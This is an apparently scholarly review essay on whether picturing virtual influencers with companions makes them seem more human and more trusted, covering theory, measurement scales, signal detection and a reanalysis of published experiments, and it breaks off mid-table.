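# Does Showing a Synthetic Persona With Companions Make It Seem Real, and Does Seeming Real Win Trust?

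## Synthetic personas and why companions might matter

A synthetic persona is an invented person whom an audience meets through computer-made images, video or text. Some operators tell the audience that the person does not exist, and others leave people to find out. The most familiar kind is the virtual influencer, which posts on social media like a human influencer and often promotes products. *Virtual influencers*, by Audrezet, Koles and colleagues, defines the term broadly enough to include cartoon figures and animals, such as Guggimon, a rabbit with 1.3 million Instagram followers. But most of the research on trust concerns personas that look like people.

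Companies like synthetic personas because they can control everything about them, from the face to the caption, but audiences tend to trust them less than they trust human influencers. In *What Drives Virtual Influencer's Impact?*, Cascio Rizzo, Berger and Villarroel Ordenes (2023) propose an easy remedy, which is to show the persona with a companion, meaning anyone, human or virtual, who appears in the same image. The companion should make the persona seem more like a person, which should in turn win it more trust.

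### Three accounts, two techniques

Lil Miquela appeared on Instagram in April 2016 as a Brazilian American teenager from Downey, California. According to Marketing Brew (2023), viewers wondered for two years whether she was a real person, a marketing stunt or something else, until the start-up Brud announced in 2018 that it had made the character. Dapper Labs, a blockchain company, bought Brud in 2021, and a team there now creates the storylines, images and captions, according to The Star (2025). The account now openly says that Lil Miquela is artificial, so viewers no longer have to guess.

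Lu do Magalu left less room for doubt, because the character's name includes the company's. The Brazilian retailer Magazine Luiza, or Magalu, created Lu for product promotions and reviews (Fortune, 2025). *Cuáles son las 10 de creadoras de contenido hechas con IA* (Duran San Juan, 2026) puts Lu's following at 9 million and Lil Miquela's at 2.2 million. Estimates of what such accounts earn vary too much to be reliable. Fortune gives about $17,000 for a Lil Miquela post, while The Star gave about $74,000 three months earlier.

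Aitana López is a newer character, launched in 2023 by the influencer agency The Clueless as a pink-haired Spanish woman in her twenties who goes to the gym and to Paris Fashion Week. The account has 391,000 Instagram followers, according to *These 5 ‘influencers’ are taking over social media* (Kandangwa, 2026). Its bio discloses vaguely that Aitana is synthetic, with the words "virtual soul" and a link to the agency. Rubén Cruz, the agency's founder, told an interviewer in 2023 that a well-known Latin American actor had nonetheless written to ask Aitana out, apparently unaware that she wasn't real. Cruz has good reason to tell that story, so it is only an anecdote, but a reader could easily miss a two-word disclosure.

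The techniques behind these characters differ in a way that matters for reading the research, though press lists now describe them all as made with AI. Lil Miquela began as a computer-graphics character, a digital figure that artists build, pose, light and render, often into an ordinary photograph. Aitana López was made with generative AI, which produces a finished picture from a written description or a few reference images. Audrezet and colleagues point out that generative AI can put a persona into new poses, outfits and settings with much less manual rendering.

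Much of the evidence on companions comes from the period when personas were made with computer graphics. The Instagram posts that Cascio Rizzo and colleagues analysed end on 9 August 2022, about two weeks before the public release of Stable Diffusion, one of the first good image generators that people could run on their own computers. Many of the personas in such samples look rendered, which gives viewers a reason to doubt them that newer images might not. Adding a companion also took more work then. A studio had to model another character or find a living person willing to pose, whereas someone using an image generator adds a few words to the description.

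### The claim, link by link

Cascio Rizzo and colleagues start from the low trust in virtual influencers and offer reasons for it. The account bios say plainly that the person is fake. The persona also cannot have eaten the meal or worn the shoes that it recommends. Their proposed way out is a chain of four links:

1. A companion appears in the picture.
2. Viewers find the persona more human-like.
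3. Viewers trust it more.
4. They engage more with the post, or more of them choose the product.

Most of these studies measure trust as a rating of how honest or trustworthy the persona seems. Engagement means likes and comments on a post, or the stated intention to like or comment.

Suppose a virtual influencer endorses a restaurant. The operator can post a picture of the character eating alone or with friends. Sharing meals and hugging are human behaviors, so the hypothesis is that viewers who see the character doing them will infer that it has friends and is a genuine social actor. The link from seeming human to being trusted is based on earlier research into machines with human features. A female voice makes a virtual assistant seem more real, a human name does something similar for a chatbot, and avatars that seem more human can earn more trust. The link from trust to action is the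 most familiar, since people tend to follow advice from sources who seem sincere, whether they are booking an apartment or buying wine.

Pictures with companions could get more likes even if companions don't make a persona seem more human. Duran San Juan mentions that Lil Miquela's account has posted pictures with the Spanish singer Rosalía, and these may collect likes from Rosalía's fans however human they think Lil Miquela is. More likes on pictures with companions would therefore be only weak evidence for the theory.

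Seeming human might also fail to win trust. T. Makana Chock of Syracuse University studies the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are more objective and accurate than people. Her group found that people who strongly hold this belief rated virtual influencers as more influential than human ones, according to *How Much Do We Trust Virtual Influencers?* (Boccacino, 2025). For these people, a companion who makes the persona seem more human could reduce its appeal.

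The argument itself has a harder problem. If viewers distrust a persona because it cannot have tried the product, showing it with companions does not remove that reason. Someone who knows that Lil Miquela is a computer graphic still knows that the character cannot taste the soup when three friends are sitting at the table. The argument works easily if companions lead viewers to forget, or to doubt, that the persona is artificial. If viewers keep it in mind, trust has to rise for some other reason, such as a feeling of warmth or familiarity. It is hard to tell which of these explanations the theory relies on, because "seeming real" can mean two things.

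### Human-like and taken for real

Perceived human-likeness is how much viewers say a persona resembles a person in looks, mind or behaviour, even if they know it is artificial. Viewers take a persona for real when they believe that it is an actual person or that the image is a photograph. Perceived realness covers both. Photorealism is how closely an image resembles a photograph, whatever it depicts. For example, a picture of a dragon can be highly photorealistic without fooling anyone.

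A viewer can find a persona human-like without believing it is real, as one Instagram comment shows. In *Is it real or not?*, Thompson, Igarashi and colleagues studied what people wrote to ten virtual influencers, all chosen for looking realistic. One commenter told a female persona "You are beautiful – but, fake", then asked how that should affect feelings about the persona's message. The commenter was not fooled, but still complimented the persona, addressed it as "you" and took its message seriously enough to worry about it.

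The rest of the material, 57,086 comments on 573 posts, contains many similar cases. Many commenters were unsure what they were looking at and asked one another. Very few praised the developers' skill with computer graphics. Commenters spoke to the persona instead, including those who insulted it, like the one who wrote "You look like a horrible useless mannequin". The pronoun is weak evidence on its own, since people also say "you" to objects such as a jammed printer, and some admirers may have believed they were writing to a real woman. Comments alone are not enough to distinguish those people from the ones who knew the persona was synthetic.

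Conversely, someone who scrolls past a stiff, blank-faced model in a clothing advertisement may take the picture for a photograph but attribute no personality to the figure. *Virtual Influencers and Intimacy* (Hughes, 2026) argues that users may also tacitly assume that a virtual influencer represents a single human, as an ordinary profile does, although corporate teams operate most of them. Such a user knows that the face is artificial but still believes in one particular person behind it, and a yes-or-no question about whether the persona is real would miss this partial belief.

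Cascio Rizzo and colleagues use "more human", "more real" and "more like real people" interchangeably. Most of their argument requires these phrases to mean human-likeness, because they assume the bios have already told viewers which influencers are synthetic. But they also predict that a companion will do little for human influencers, because a human's realness is not in doubt. That reasoning is about whether viewers believe the influencer is real. A study could support either version of the argument without testing the other.

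On 31 August 2026 Instagram renamed its "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile" and announced that it would limit recommendations for accounts that feature an AI-generated person without the label. It acted after users complained about profiles that had seemed to belong to real people, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026). Operators who apply the label voluntarily lose no reach, and those whom the company flags by mistake can appeal. In this literature, a label is any statement telling viewers that a persona or image is artificial, or that it is human. It can change what viewers believe without changing how human-like the face looks. To the extent that Instagram's detection works, more viewers will believe that a synthetic persona is artificial, as did the commenter who wrote "beautiful – but, fake". With those viewers, companions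 can help only by making the persona seem more human-like.

### What the theories predict

Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute human characteristics, intentions, feelings or a mind to something that is not human. In an influential 2007 account, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people do this more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind, when they want to explain or predict what a thing will do, and when they lack social contact. A companion plausibly works through the first of these, because seeing two friends at a table reminds viewers of what they know about friendship, which they then apply to the persona. The theory therefore predicts that a persona will seem more human when pictured with a companion than when pictured alone. It gives less reason to expect the type of companion to matter, although a living person who treats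 the persona as a friend is a stronger hint of humanity than a second rendered figure, which may just remind viewers of a video game.

Social presence theory leads to a similar prediction. John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie introduced the idea in a 1976 book about telecommunications to describe how strongly a medium conveys the other party as a person. A telephone call has more social presence than a letter. Chock similarly writes that people apply real-world social rules to avatars even when they know the avatars are virtual, and respond more strongly when an avatar makes eye contact and shows emotion. Companions give a persona something to show emotion about, but they may also reduce its eye contact, because a figure laughing with a friend is usually not looking at the viewer. On this theory, then, the gain should depend on the pose, and a persona that attends only to its companion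 could leave the viewer feeling less addressed than if the persona were alone.

Older research on human profiles offers some support for both ideas. In 2008 Stephanie Tong and colleagues showed students mock Facebook profiles that differed only in the number of friends, from about 100 to about 900. The students found the owner most socially attractive with around 300 friends, and less so with fewer or more. Joseph Walther and colleagues reported in the same year that a profile owner looked more physically attractive when the friends who had posted on the page were good-looking, even though the owner's photograph stayed the same. Drew Walker and Edward Vul also found in 2014 that people rate a face as slightly more attractive in a group photograph than alone, perhaps because the visual system averages the faces together. In *AI Avatars and Virtual Influencers*, a doctoral thesis from Hong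 Kong Polytechnic University, Qu (2025) cites such research as a reason to expect that companions matter for virtual influencers too.

That research complicates the four-link chain, however. Its viewers had no reason to doubt that they were judging people. Company changed how popular or attractive somebody looked, and human-likeness played no part. If the same thing happens with synthetic personas, a companion could raise likes, and perhaps trust, without the second link. It would also help human influencers, contrary to what Cascio Rizzo and colleagues expect. Comparing a companion's effect on synthetic and human influencers is therefore one of the more informative tests a study can make.

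Consistency theory suggests that the companion's identity matters too. Qu argues that people prefer things whose parts fit together, partly because they take less effort to process. Digital agents seem more likeable and persuasive when their words match their manner, and avatars are less appealing when their voice does not suit their face. Qu extends the principle to the surroundings. A virtual influencer fits with a virtual background and a virtual friend, so viewers should trust it more in that setting than beside a human. Human influencers should be largely unaffected, because viewers are less uncertain about what they are looking at and so rely less on the cues around it.

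The strong form of the theory predicts that people will trust a persona less beside a real person than alone, because the contrast makes it clear that one of the two does not belong. Qu's hypothesis is weaker and predicts only that a persona earns more trust beside another virtual character than beside a human. This does not contradict Cascio Rizzo and colleagues, because trust could be lowest for the persona alone, higher with a human, and highest with another virtual character. Testing that order requires an experiment with all three pictures, and Qu's companion experiment did not show the persona alone.

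The prediction also depends on what the viewer believes. If the viewer takes a photorealistic persona for a real person, a human friend is consistent with that belief and a cartoon companion looks odd. Consistency theory thus favours virtual companions for Lu do Magalu and human companions for an unlabelled Aitana López.

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to a robot as it grows more human-like, up to a point just short of full likeness, where the feeling drops sharply into unease. It recovers only when the likeness is nearly complete. This dip is called the uncanny valley, and Chock expects a persona in it to lose trust and make viewers feel deceived. The theory does not cover companions, but it has implications for them. A real face in the same frame gives viewers a standard of comparison that a second virtual figure does not, so a skin texture that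 passes unnoticed alone may look wrong beside real skin.

It is unclear how far today's personas sit in the uncanny valley, and two studies summarised by Audrezet and colleagues conflict. Kim and colleagues found that people rated virtual influencers of middling realism the eeriest and highly realistic ones the least eerie, which roughly matches Mori's curve. Yan and colleagues found that personas indistinguishable from humans had less social presence than animated or non-human ones, and attributed this partly to an uncanny impression. If Kim and colleagues are right, better image generators move personas out of the valley, and warnings from the computer-graphics period apply less each year.

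Qu also interprets one result as a sign of the uncanny valley, but in this case the interpretation looks doubtful. In an experiment with 207 American participants, a human-like virtual influencer scored 2.63 out of 7 for trustworthiness and a human influencer scored 3.22. Both conditions used the same picture and differed only in the description, so unease at an almost-human face cannot explain the gap. Being told that the person was virtual lowered participants' trust. The anime version scored 2.75, which was not statistically different from the score for the human-like virtual influencer.

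Joseph Walther and Malcolm Parks proposed warranting theory in 2002 to explain how people judge the claims others make about themselves online. The less a viewer thinks the subject could have manipulated a cue, the more warranting value it has. Anyone can write "I am good-looking" on their own profile, but getting friends to write it is harder. When Walther and colleagues tested the idea on mock Facebook pages in 2009, friends' remarks about the owner's looks influenced viewers' judgments more than the owner's own remarks did.

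A photograph with a friend used to be fairly good evidence that somebody existed, because a second person had to be there and agree to it. For a synthetic persona, the strength of this evidence depends on who the companion is. When Brud's account showed Lil Miquela with Bermuda, another virtual character, the picture was no evidence at all, since Brud had made both of them. A picture with Rosalía is stronger evidence, especially if Rosalía posts it too, because Brud does not control her account. It would show that a real singer was willing to appear with the character, which may indicate something about the standing of the company behind it, but it would not prove that Lil Miquela is a person.

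An operator can now use an image generator to produce a dinner with six laughing friends in under a minute, and a viewer who knows this should give the friends no weight as evidence that the persona is real. Warranting theory therefore predicts that the effect of showing companions will decline over time, and more steeply among viewers who understand the technology. Anthropomorphism predicts no such decline, because a scene of friendship can bring to mind ideas about people whether or not viewers believe it took place. The two predictions differ most clearly for the newest images, which the older studies could not include.

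The table lists what each theory implies for a human-looking persona. Unless noted otherwise, the implications are for a viewer who knows or suspects that the persona is artificial.

| Theory | Persona alone | With a human | With another virtual character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | Lowest human-likeness | Gain | Gain, perhaps smaller |
| Social presence | Depends on eye contact and expression | Gain, if the persona does not ignore the viewer | Gain, on the same condition |
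| Consistency theory | No firm prediction | Loss; no loss if viewers take the persona for real | Gain; loss if viewers take the persona for real |
| Uncanny valley | Unease if the figure is nearly human | More unease, by contrast with a real face | Little change |
| Warranting theory | Only cues that the operator controls | Gain if the companion is hard to fake, shrinking as image generators spread | Little or no gain |

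## How perceived human-likeness and trust are measured

Most studies that test these predictions use questionnaires. Participants look at a post and answer questions on numbered scales, and the researchers average the answers into one score for human-likeness and another for trust. Other researchers observe what people do with money or personal details, or ask them to sort pictures into real and AI-made. A companion could raise one of these measures without changing the others.

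### Rating how human a persona seems

Cascio Rizzo and colleagues measured human-likeness with nine items adapted from a 2022 study of customer-service chatbots by Cammy Crolic and colleagues. Participants rated to what extent the virtual influencer "came alive (like a person) in your mind", had some humanlike qualities or seemed like a person, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to a great extent). Participants had just read that virtual influencers "look human but are not", so the scores do not show whether anyone took the persona for real.

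Participants' answers to the nine items agreed closely. Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how strongly answers to a set of items go together, was .96. This implies an average correlation of about .73 between any two items. Such close agreement makes the average score stable, but it also suggests that participants were answering much the same question nine times, and it does not show what that question was. Someone who simply liked the picture might give high ratings on every item.

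In *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect* (2017), Ho and MacDorman tried to separate humanness from other impressions. Their humanness index asks raters to score a character on five pairs of opposites: inanimate–living, synthetic–real, mechanical movement–biological movement, human-made–humanlike, and without definite lifespan–mortal. Each pair has a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. To test the index, 1,311 students rated short videos of 12 characters, ranging from a Roomba vacuum cleaner to two real people. They also rated eeriness and attractiveness, because a measure of humanness should not just track those impressions. Humanness was almost unrelated to eeriness (correlation .04). It still rose with attractiveness (.36), though much less than in the researchers' earlier version of the index (.61).

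Some of these pairs suit Instagram badly. Raters can't judge movement from a still photograph. Lil Miquela is both human-made and humanlike, so raters have to guess what the ends of that scale mean. A viewer who knows that the character is a computer graphic can correctly answer "synthetic" however human it looks, so the index mixes human-likeness with knowledge of what the persona is.

Looking human is also different from seeming to have a mind, and Stein et al. wrote a separate six-item scale for each in an experiment published in *New Media & Society*. The visual scale includes "The streamer looks like an artificial character" and "The facial and body expressions of the streamer seem natural". The mental scale includes "The streamer seems to have their own personality" and "The streamer appears soulless to me". Answers run from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree), and the researchers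 reverse the scores of negative items.

The 179 participants watched a three-minute video of either a human video-game streamer or CodeMiko, a digital character that mirrors the movements of a living streamer, Youna Kang. CodeMiko scored lower than the human streamer on both visual human-likeness (2.75 against 3.97) and mental human-likeness (3.35 against 4.07). The two measures correlated at .60, so they overlap but are not interchangeable. Participants who rated a streamer's mind as more human also reported a stronger sense of social involvement with the streamer (a correlation of .27). The correlation between visual human-likeness and social involvement was weak and not statistically significant (.10). Showing a persona with friends doesn't change how realistically it is rendered but may suggest that it has a social life, so it should affect the mental score more than the visual one. A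 study that averages the two scores could miss or misdescribe this effect.

Researchers have not settled on a common definition of anthropomorphism. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) cites a review by Damholdt and colleagues, who found seven definitions across 57 studies. Measures in recent chatbot research vary just as much. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) used a single question, answered on a scale from 1 (completely machine-like) to 7 (completely human-like). *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) used a seven-item scale entirely about mind, with items on free will, consciousness and desires. *I am here for you* (2025), a study of teenagers and chatbots, averaged ratings on five pairs of opposing descriptions, including "communicates poorly" and "communicates clearly". A chatbot could score high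 on that pair by writing clearly, even if it did not seem human.

Popularity is also a poor guide to quality. The HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University website on human–robot interaction research, scores questionnaires by how many good-practice guidelines their developers followed. Ho and MacDorman's scales score 69% (nine of 13 guidelines) in its entry *Uncanny Valley Effect* (2025). The reviewers objected that the developers had not confirmed the structure on a new sample, and had tested validity only by correlating the scales with one another. The entry also misprints "mortal" as "immortal", so both ends of one humanness item mean the same thing, and researchers should copy the items from the original paper instead. Godspeed, a widely used set of robot questionnaires from 2009, scores 23% in the entry *Godspeed scale* (2024). The Scale of Social Robot Anthropomorphism scores 92%,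 but its developers wrote it for robots.

Some evidence suggests that even simple ratings reflect a real difference in how people think. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people talk to a chatbot that behaved in human-like ways either often or rarely. On four survey questions with a five-point scale, ratings averaged 4 for the more human-like chatbot and 3.25 for the other. The researchers also analysed how participants described the chatbot in their own words, using AnthroScore, a method that hides each mention of the chatbot and uses a language model to estimate whether a human or a non-human pronoun fits better. In typical descriptions, a human pronoun was four times as likely as a non-human one for the more human-like chatbot, and three times as likely for the other.

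An indirect measure like this avoids having to ask people whether the chatbot seems human. It would need adjusting for virtual influencers, whose names and pictures lead people to write "she" or "he" anyway. Another recent option is a questionnaire about people's experiences of interacting with artificial agents, which Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues (2025) developed and validated in *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)*. That validation may not carry over to Instagram posts, because scrolling past a photograph involves very little interaction.

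### Rating trust and observing it

For trust, Cascio Rizzo and colleagues used two items, "trustworthy" and "honest". The answers correlated at .79, which gives the pair a reliability of about .88 on the same scale as alpha, a good result for such a short measure. A common longer alternative is the trustworthiness scale from Roobina Ohanian's 1990 questionnaire about celebrity endorsers. Its five items are also pairs of opposites: dishonest–honest, insincere–sincere, undependable–dependable, unreliable–reliable and untrustworthy–trustworthy.

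The main advantage of the longer scale is breadth, since reliability would rise only to about .95 if all five items correlated as strongly as the two. A viewer may find a persona sincere and still not rely on its advice. Ohanian also measured expertise and attractiveness separately, which helps a researcher check whether a persona has become more trusted or just more attractive.

However, Ohanian wrote these items for people, and they fit a synthetic persona awkwardly. Lu do Magalu has no intentions, honest or dishonest, so a participant who gives the character a high score may be thinking of the retailer, the caption or the product. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in their chatbot research, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, by asking separately whether people trusted the system, whether they trusted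 its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than other humans.

Participants risk no money when they give such ratings, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues added a trust game with money at stake. Each participant received 100 points, convertible into cash, and the number they chose to send to the chatbot was the measure of trust. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the chatbot could then return some of it. For example, someone who sends 40 points keeps 60, and the chatbot receives 120. The participant ends up with 110 if the chatbot returns 50, but only 60 if it returns nothing.

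The game was part of an experiment in which 2,400 people in six countries first talked to versions of the same chatbot that differed in how human-like they seemed. The most human-like version used a human name, an informal tone, varied response times and warmer language. It scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale than the least human-like version, but participants entrusted it with practically the same amount. The sample was large enough to rule out an average difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Self-reported trust did not rise overall either. Brazilian participants reported more trust in the human-like chatbot, but this finding is tentative because only about 100 people per country talked to each version.

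The game may have hidden an effect because the researchers told participants that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points. A player with that goal would return nothing, and a friendlier manner gives little reason to expect otherwise. The amount sent also depends on how much people enjoy a gamble, which adds noise even though random assignment spreads the gamblers evenly across the versions. And the game tests whether people expect the other player to share, whereas the follower of a virtual influencer has to decide whether a restaurant is any good.

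Field experiments come closer to an ordinary decision. *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2020) reports an experiment with an American clothing retailer that bought used clothes from its customers. A customer described the clothes to a chatbot, received a cash offer and, if satisfied, printed a shipping label. The researchers randomly varied the offer and gave the chatbot different combinations of three human-like features: humour, delays before replying and social presence, which includes cues such as a greeting with a human name.

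More customers completed the sale when the chatbot had human-like features, but customers who encountered all three features also became more sensitive to the size of the offer. Schanke and colleagues suggest that people scrutinise an offer more when it seems to come from a person, who might be trying to cheat them. If so, suspicion rose along with sales, which makes a completed sale an imperfect measure of trust. Willingness to share personal information is arguably a better measure. The researchers found descriptive evidence that customers more readily gave the human-like chatbot the details needed for the sale, which may explain part of the increase in sales.

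Much of the research on virtual influencers measures neither kind of behaviour. Cascio Rizzo and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to choose a bar, which is another rating. Real likes and comments are actions, but a follower gives up almost nothing by leaving them.

### Sorting real pictures from AI-made ones

Researchers can test whether viewers take an image for real by mixing AI-generated images with photographs and asking people to sort them. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, define a set of AI images as more photorealistic the worse people are at telling them from photographs. They prefer sorting to questions such as "Is the image photorealistic?", which record an opinion and may hint at the expected answer.

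Accuracy alone can mislead. Kamali and colleagues' picture set had 450 AI images and 149 photographs. If every picture came up equally often, a participant who called all of them AI-made would be right 75% of the time, even if they couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Signal detection theory avoids this problem by separating the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to favour one answer.

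Suppose that the task is to detect AI images. A hit is an AI image that the viewer calls AI-made. A false alarm is a photograph that the viewer calls AI-made. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that viewers cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart, and higher values mean that they can do so more easily. Response bias is the tendency to favour one answer whatever the picture. A common measure of it is

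c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

With these definitions, a positive c means viewers lean towards answering "real". The formulas assume that viewers' impressions of each kind of picture follow a bell curve and that the two curves are equally wide. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite z, so researchers adjust them slightly.

Here is an invented example. Two groups each see 100 AI images and 100 photographs, and both call 80 of the AI images real.

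| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AI images it calls real | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Photographs it calls real | 80 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Hit rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| d′ | −0.84 − (−0.84) = 0 | −0.84 − (−2.05) = 1.21 |
| c | 0.84 | 1.45 |

Group A cannot tell AI images from photographs. It calls 40 pictures AI-made, and only half of them are, which is no better than guessing. Group B calls 178 of the 200 pictures real, but when it does call a picture AI-made, it is right 20 times out of 22. It can see a difference but is reluctant to say so. If Group B lost its bias toward answering "real" and kept the same sensitivity (d′), it would classify about 73% of each kind correctly. A warning that half the pictures were fake could therefore help Group B a good deal. In Group A, it would only lead people to reject more photographs along with the AI images.

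If viewers more often call a persona real when it appears with friends, the friends may have made the image harder to distinguish from a photograph, or they may have made viewers readier to call any picture real, which is a response bias. To find out which, a researcher would also have to show photographs of real people, alone and with friends. If the friends changed only response bias, viewers would also call the real people real more often when they appeared with friends.

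Participants in a sorting task know that some of the pictures are fake, which a person scrolling through Instagram may never consider. Sorting also measures how people judge the image, not the character, so a viewer might spot a badly drawn hand and still find the persona warm and human-like. And some pictures have no correct answer, such as a photograph of a real street into which artists have rendered Lil Miquela.

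### Prompted answers and general liking

A demand effect occurs when participants give the answers they think the researchers want. A question can also suggest an idea to participants who have no wish to please. In their first experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people rate a chatbot after a short conversation, and 75% rated it at least somewhat conscious. When the same people described in their own words what had made the chatbot feel human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while about a third mentioned the flow of the conversation. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because people may hold a belief without thinking it worth mentioning. Still, it is hard to believe that a chat about everyday topics such as food convinced three-quarters of them that they had met a conscious being.

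In companion experiments, asking whether a persona seems like a person may raise all the scores, but the difference between a persona alone and one with a friend can remain. Cascio Rizzo and colleagues also showed each participant only one version of the picture, which made the study's purpose harder to guess. The order of their questions is a bigger concern. Participants rated the influencer's human-likeness on nine items, then rated trust, and then said whether they would like the post or comment on it. Answering the human-likeness questions first may have led them to base their trust ratings more on human-likeness than they otherwise would. Researchers could check this by asking half the sample about trust first, or by measuring trust and human-likeness in different people.

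The halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the ratings of specific traits, is harder to deal with. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and character agreed too closely to be separate judgments. Ratings of artificial characters show the same pattern. Ho and MacDorman point out that the Godspeed scores for anthropomorphism, animacy and likeability had correlations between .67 and .89, so they may not measure distinct things.

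Some definitions of perceived human-likeness include liking. Ma and Li (2023), in *How humanlike is enough?*, distinguished "mindful" anthropomorphism, a conscious judgment that a figure looks human, from "mindless" anthropomorphism, in which people respond socially without reflection. They measured the mindful kind on a 10-point scale with pairs such as artificial–lifelike, and the mindless kind by how likable, sociable, friendly and personal the influencer seemed. The mindless score predicted social involvement with the influencer far better than the mindful score. This is unsurprising, and weak evidence that seeming human creates a bond, because the involvement scale also had items about liking to see the influencer and feeling comfortable with them.

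A halo effect could produce much of the pattern that the four-link chain predicts. A picture of friends at a bar may be more pleasant than one of someone sitting alone, and viewers who like it more might rate the persona as both more human and more honest without either judgment causing the other. In one experiment, Cascio Rizzo and colleagues found that a companion raised a virtual influencer's likeability from 3.39 to 3.85 and also raised trust. They argue from a mediation analysis that likeability does not explain the results, but such an analysis cannot easily separate ratings that overlap this much. Measuring trusting behaviour would be more informative than ratings, especially some time after participants saw the picture.

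High human-likeness scores also do not show that anyone was deceived. Ma and Li showed 298 Americans an Instagram advertisement with either a real human or one of three virtual influencers. The most realistic virtual influencer averaged 6.71 out of 10 for looking human, natural and lifelike, and the real human averaged 6.33. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither score was close to 10. Viewers may have thought both were real but heavily retouched, or suspected both of being artificial. Ma and Li could have found out which by also asking viewers whether the person in the advertisement existed.

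## Experiments that add or change a companion

The simplest way to test whether a companion changes how people see a persona is to show the persona alone to one group and with a companion to another, then compare the ratings. Cascio Rizzo and colleagues did this twice in their 2023 preprint, in Studies 2 and 3, which follow an analysis of real Instagram posts. Ying Qu and Eunsoo Baek asked which kind of companion earns a persona more trust, and their answer conflicts with what Cascio Rizzo's team now reports.

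### One bar, two pictures

For Study 2, the researchers recruited 140 people through Prolific, an online panel, and showed them an Instagram post endorsing a bar. All participants read that the post came from a virtual influencer named Isla Robin. They were randomly assigned to see a picture of Isla Robin either alone or with another person. They then rated the character's human-likeness and trustworthiness, and how likely they would be to like or comment on the post.

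| Rating (1 to 7) | Alone | With companion | Gain | p value | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 3.15 | 3.70 | 0.55 | .033 | 0.37 |
| Trust | 2.71 | 3.31 | 0.60 | .005 | 0.48 |
| Intended engagement | 1.62 | 2.33 | 0.71 | .013 | 0.43 |

The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the companion had no effect. The last column compares each gain with the spread of individual answers. Its values are calculated from the paper's test statistics, assuming groups of equal size. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the companion would give the higher trust rating about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the companion had no effect.

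These are respectable effects for such a small change to a picture, but even with the companion, none of the average ratings reached 4, the middle of the scale. An engagement score of 2.33 still means that most people did not expect to like the post or comment on it.

The gain in human-likeness is also the least certain of the three. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.04 to 1.06 points, so the companion may have made Isla Robin seem much more human or hardly more human. This uncertainty matters because human-likeness is the link that distinguishes this theory from the ordinary idea that people like pictures of friends.

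### How much of the effect runs through human-likeness

To test the whole chain at once, Cascio Rizzo and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through variables measured along the way. It has three steps here:

1. The companion raised human-likeness by 0.55 points.
2. Among people who saw the same picture, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.40 more points of trust.
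3. Among people who saw the same picture and gave the same human-likeness rating, each extra point of trust went with 0.57 more points of intended engagement.

Multiplying the steps gives the part of the engagement gain that travels along the full chain:

0.55 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.13.

The confidence interval for this product runs from 0.01 to 0.28, so it only just excludes zero. The chain in the theory accounts for a little under a fifth of the total engagement gain of 0.71 points.

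The preprint nonetheless describes the result as "full mediation", based on a significance test. Once the analysis accounts for human-likeness and trust, the companion's remaining effect on engagement is 0.27 points, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.76. The researchers treat this effect as absent because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes 0.71, the entire gain. With 140 participants, the study is too small to show whether the companion affects engagement entirely through the two ratings or entirely independently of them.

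The sources of the remaining gain in engagement can be calculated from the paper's coefficients. The companion raised trust by 0.60 points. Human-likeness accounts for 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 of those points, so the other 0.38 arose some other way. Multiplying 0.38 by 0.57 gives 0.22 points of engagement. A further 0.10 points must have come from human-likeness raising engagement without first raising trust.

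| Route from companion to intended engagement | Points | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, then trust | 0.13 | 18% |
| Trust, but not human-likeness | 0.22 | 31% |
| Human-likeness, but not trust | 0.10 | 14% |
| Neither | 0.27 | 38% |

The points add up to slightly more than 0.71 because of rounding, and each estimate is imprecise. Still, rated human-likeness left nearly two-thirds of the extra trust unexplained. Measurement noise can't explain much of that share. It would make human-likeness seem to matter less than it does, but participants answered the nine human-likeness items too consistently for the effect to be large. Something else about the picture apparently made Isla Robin seem more honest. Even the 0.13 depends on the assumption that human-likeness causes trust, which a correlation between two ratings cannot establish.

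### Calling the same figure human

In Study 3, with 280 participants, the researchers used the same two versions of the post but also told some people that the poster was a virtual influencer and others that the poster was a human influencer, which made four groups. Participants again rated trust and engagement, and this time they also rated how likely they would be to choose the bar in future.

| Rating (1 to 7) | Called virtual, alone | Called virtual, with companion | Called human, alone | Called human, with companion |
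|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.78 | 3.58 | 3.99 | 3.97 |
| Intended engagement | 1.62 | 2.36 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
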